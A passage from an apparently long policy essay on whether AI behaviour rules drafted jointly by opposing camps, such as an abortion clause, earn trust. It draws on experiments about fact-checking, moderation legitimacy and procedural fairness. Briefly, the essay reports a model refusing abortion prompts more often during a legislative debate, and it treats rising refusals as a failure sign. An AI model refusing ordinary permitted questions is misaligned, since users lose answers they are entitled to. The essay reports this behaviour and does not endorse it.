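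*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,810 Americans saw 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the participant's group, the misleading posts carried no warning, a short warning from expert fact-checkers, a short warning from community fact-checkers, or a community note explaining what was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the community warning and 0.63 for the note. Trust rose with the explanation, not with crediting ordinary users. Both Biden and Trump supporters trusted notes more than expert warnings, although Trump supporters trusted notes less than Biden supporters did (0.58 against 0.68).

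*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that no group in the experiment read explanations by experts. The experiment therefore can't show whether people prefer explanations from their peers. For an abortion panel, it suggests that publishing the reasons for a clause could matter as much as publishing its authors' names. If the camps agreed for different reasons, each can publish its own.

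Studies of content moderation, in which a platform decides which posts to remove or label, address more directly who should have the power to decide. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users real posts with randomly chosen rulings, and varied who had supposedly made each ruling. On a legitimacy score with a 20-point range, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries of users and 1.8 higher than algorithms. Agreement with the ruling mattered far more, with a shift from strong disagreement to strong agreement raising the score by about 7.4 points.

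Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, therefore asked 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. Each participant rated 20 hypothetical panels that would judge whether posts were harmfully misleading:

| Who decides | Average legitimacy, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 3 experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| 3 laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
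| 3 laypeople, nationally representative | 3.45 |
| 3 users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |
| 30 laypeople, politically balanced, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the posts | 4.15 |
| 30 laypeople, nationally representative, who do the same | 4.21 |

The company's chief executive, deciding alone, did no better than a coin flip. This is encouraging for people who want to take political rules away from developers, although a lone executive is a harsher comparison than a policy team with a published process. Political balance helped a panel of three, but a larger panel did just as well if it was nationally representative. Increasing the panel from 30 to 3,000 people brought no further gain.

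Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert ones, and Democrats did the reverse. A developer that wants both parties' trust may therefore need both lay people and experts. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set guardrails for AI.

Neither experiment tested joint drafting. The panels judged individual posts rather than writing rules, and "politically balanced" meant a mixed jury in which neither side had a veto.

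### Whether a fair procedure helps the losers accept

Psychologists have long argued that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if the procedure was fair. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tested this in 28 Swedish experiments. In some, they gave school classes an average of about $290 to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. In others, people read about a policy decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied how the group or authority decided, for example by a direct vote or by leaving it to experts.

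Getting the outcome they preferred typically affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. In one experiment with adults, replacing experts with a local referendum raised acceptance by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.40. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made any difference. In two survey experiments reported in Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, a welcome outcome made a decision much more acceptable, but having influence over it generally didn't.

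These results are a problem for joint drafting because they suggest that people will judge Clause B mainly by whether they like it. They may still like a jointly written clause better than one written by their opponents, just as each side in the PARETO study preferred the balanced answer to the other side's. But if the benefit comes from the text, a company could write an equal-length clause alone and gain most of the same acceptance. Joint drafting would then help find a good text, but the authors' names would add little.

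Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers should compare participatory procedures with ordinary decision-making by representatives, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. Joint authorship is easier to defend by this standard. The ordinary procedure for a behaviour policy is a company writing the rule, so opponents of abortion don't have to be delighted with Clause B, only readier to accept it than if the company had imposed it.

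Irish research shows that procedure can make that kind of difference. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, told 1,308 people that parliament had decided against their wishes on a universal basic income. When a representative panel of citizens had first recommended the same decision, respondents' ratings of its fairness and their willingness to accept it both rose by about 60% of a standard deviation, a substantial effect for people who had lost. The effect fell by roughly half if the panel over-represented graduates or the respondent's opponents by 5 percentage points, and an excess of 20 points could remove it.

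This could cause trouble if the camps have equal numbers of seats. In the Pew poll, 36% of Americans wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, so giving opponents half the seats over-represents them by 14 percentage points. A supporter of legal abortion who knows only that number might well call the panel rigged. The developer should explain that the extra seats don't let opponents pass a clause without the other camp's support. The experiment didn't include such a panel, so nobody knows how many people this explanation would satisfy.

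### The missing experiment

A search found no experiments that vary who wrote an AI system's rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies the related question of which ways of regulating AI the public prefers, but it doesn't separate people's views of a rule from their views of its author.

A suitable experiment would recruit 1,600 supporters of legal abortion and 1,600 opponents. Everyone would read exactly the same text of Clause B, but researchers would randomly tell people to suppose one of four things about its origin:

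- The company's staff wrote it.
- Independent experts wrote it.
- Both camps advised the company, which then wrote it.
- Both camps wrote it, and either could have blocked it.

Half of each group would also read a short explanation of the clause. Everyone would then see an answer that follows the clause but puts the other camp's case first. They would rate how fair the rule is and say whether the company should keep it. A month later, the researchers would show them an angry post about the rule from someone on their own side and ask the same questions again.

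If 400 people from each camp read each account of who wrote the clause, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If joint authorship earns trust, both camps should trust the version with a veto more than the company's version. If they trust it no more than the version in which the camps only advised, the veto adds nothing to trust, though it may still produce a better clause.

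The experiment would probably overstate the real-life effect, since everyone in it learns who wrote the rule and most chatbot users won't. X addresses this by telling users that "readers added context", wording that de la Fuente and colleagues consider a key reason for trust in Community Notes. An answer under Clause B could carry a similar line, such as "Supporters and opponents of legal abortion each wrote their own case."

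### Whether the rule deserves acceptance

Surveys can't settle whether joint authorship earns trust, because a large camp may be happy with a rule that treats a small one badly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) starts from the idea that law has a special claim to obedience because the political community writes it. It proposes that the public should also write the rules for important AI models, adopting them openly, publishing the reasons and amending them through public procedures. The rules would also specify who may depart from them and how they must justify doing so. For private developers, the rules could come from bodies such as municipal authorities, professional organisations with public duties, or industry groups supervised by a regulator.

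Joint drafting goes only part of the way towards earning trust, since nobody elects the drafters. The best argument for its fairness is that, on a question of values, people on both sides had a drafter who shared their view and could have blocked the rule. That is a better reason to accept a rule than a company's employees having thought it sensible, but it gives no reason to people whose view no drafter shared.

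### Objections and replies

#### False agreement and false balance

Two camps can agree on the wording of a rule but interpret it differently, although showing each camp sample answers before the vote should reveal most of these differences. They can also agree to treat a settled fact as an open question, which would mislead users even if both camps fully understood the rule.

Readers find it hard to correct for false balance. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side of various questions. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided. Metaxa and Engler warn in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that making models politically neutral could reduce their truthfulness.

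The reply is to keep facts out of the vote, but that isn't quite enough under Clause B, because each camp writes its own case. If the opponents' text claimed that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer, the model would repeat the claim in every answer. Reviewers without a vote therefore need the power to strike false statements from either text. Some people will call them biased, so the reviewers should publish their evidence for each decision.

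#### People in neither camp

Rivals sometimes find it easy to agree on rules that disadvantage outsiders. America's two main parties set up the Commission on Presidential Debates in 1987, and from 2000 it admitted to its debates only candidates with at least 15% support in national polls. No third-party candidate ever qualified under that rule.

Clause B has a similar fault. An answer with one case for legal abortion and one against it may leave out the many people who want it to be legal only in some circumstances. Leaving groups out also reduces trust. Germann cites several studies in which people saw official bodies as less legitimate if women or ethnic minorities were under-represented.

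Before the final vote, the panel could show the draft to people outside both camps, publish their objections and answer them. Here it should probably add a third, shorter case to the clause. This gives outsiders a hearing without adding another veto, though some of them will reasonably say it isn't enough.

#### Leaders who lose their followers

Political leaders who compromise can lose supporters, as happened in Northern Ireland. David Trimble of the Ulster Unionist Party and John Hume of the nationalist SDLP shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their part in the 1998 peace agreement. By 2003, harder-line rivals had overtaken both their parties in Assembly elections. An advocacy group leader who signs Clause B could likewise lose donors and members to a group that denounces it.

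The Good Friday Agreement outlasted the electoral success of the parties that led its negotiation. In 2007 the two harder-line parties, the DUP and Sinn Féin, went into government together under a modified version of it. An agreement can survive after the people who made it lose power if their successors also have a share of power and something to lose by leaving. This is an argument for giving seats on a drafting panel to each camp rather than to particular leaders. Letting citizens vote on the text would also spare advocates from having to approve it themselves.

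#### Consultation without power

A company can invite both camps to take part, publicise their involvement and then write the rules it wants. Governments have done much the same. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention, a panel of 150 randomly chosen citizens, "without a filter". Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) note in *Scaling Up?* that the government rejected 53% of them and watered down or otherwise changed another 37%.

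An experiment with 1,309 Irish people suggests that ignoring a citizens' panel loses most of the trust it could have earned. Researchers described different ways of reaching a decision to the participants, all of whom were on the losing side. Involving a panel made the process seem fairer and the decision easier to accept, but mostly when the decision followed the panel's advice. Having voters overturn the advice in a referendum was no better than having politicians do it. Explaining why the advice was rejected may help a little. In separate research, Esaiasson found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, but that people on the losing side struggled to believe anyone had listened.

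The remedy is for the company to promise in writing, before drafting starts, that it will adopt any clause that passes. It can keep a short list of grounds for refusal, such as legal duties and serious safety risks, and publish its reasons whenever it uses one. The company could still break the promise, but if the promise is in a contract with the camps, they could threaten legal action as well as bad publicity.

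#### Governments that want seats for their allies

An administration that buys AI models, or threatens their makers with consumer-protection cases as the FTC's proposal does, could suggest whom a company should invite to a joint panel. Metaxa and Engler think companies already choose their models' politics partly in response to "prevailing political headwinds". A joint panel might make such pressure easier to apply, because an administration that filled one camp's seats with allies would have a veto over the clause.

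Joint authorship could also help a company resist political pressure. An official who wants the abortion clause changed would have to win over half of each camp, and the company could truthfully say that it cannot change the text alone. To make it harder for officials to pack the group with allies, the organisers should draw drafters at random within each camp and publish any contact with officials about who gets a seat. Seating a president's allies may not increase public acceptance much anyway. *Legitimizing Agencies* reports experiments in which expertise made government agencies' decisions seem more legitimate, while the president's involvement had no consistent effect. These safeguards would not stop a government from passing a law that dictates the answer, in which case the company would need to rely more on the courts than on the drafters.

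### Signs of success and failure

Suppose someone posts a screenshot of an answer under Clause B in which the opponents' case comes first, and a million people see it with a caption saying that the chatbot is against abortion. The order was random, as the camps had agreed. If an abortion-rights group explains publicly that it wrote the second half and accepted the random order, joint authorship will have earned trust that the company's press office couldn't earn alone. The camps' signatures will have added very little trust if only the company defends the rule.

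Other events would be informative too:

| Event | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One camp dislikes how the clause works | It proposes an amendment or waits for the renewal vote | It withdraws, or lobbies the company in private |
| A clause is inconvenient for the company | The company keeps it | The company overrides it with new instructions to the model |
| An election or a new abortion law approaches | The model's answers stay the same | The model starts refusing questions |
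| Researchers survey people who took no part | People in both camps accept the rule more readily than one the company wrote | Acceptance rises in one camp and falls in the other |
| The clause expires | Half of each camp votes to renew it | One camp lets it lapse |

Outsiders can watch for some of these without the company's help. Metaxa and Engler run a system that puts the same questions to AI models every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, the system recorded GPT-5 refusing prompts about abortion more often. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. They caution that this doesn't prove why the answers changed. If something similar happened under a joint clause, the arbiter should ask the company to explain it.

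Some signs are easy to misread. A lack of complaints may only mean that few people know the rule exists. A chatbot's popularity doesn't show that people trust its rules either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found in three surveys of about 1,000 people each that they distinguish between trusting an AI tool and trusting its makers. A camp's withdrawal is also ambiguous. It may leave because the company broke its promise, which is the company's failure, or because it would do better under the fallback, which means the organisers chose the wrong fallback and can correct it before the next attempt.
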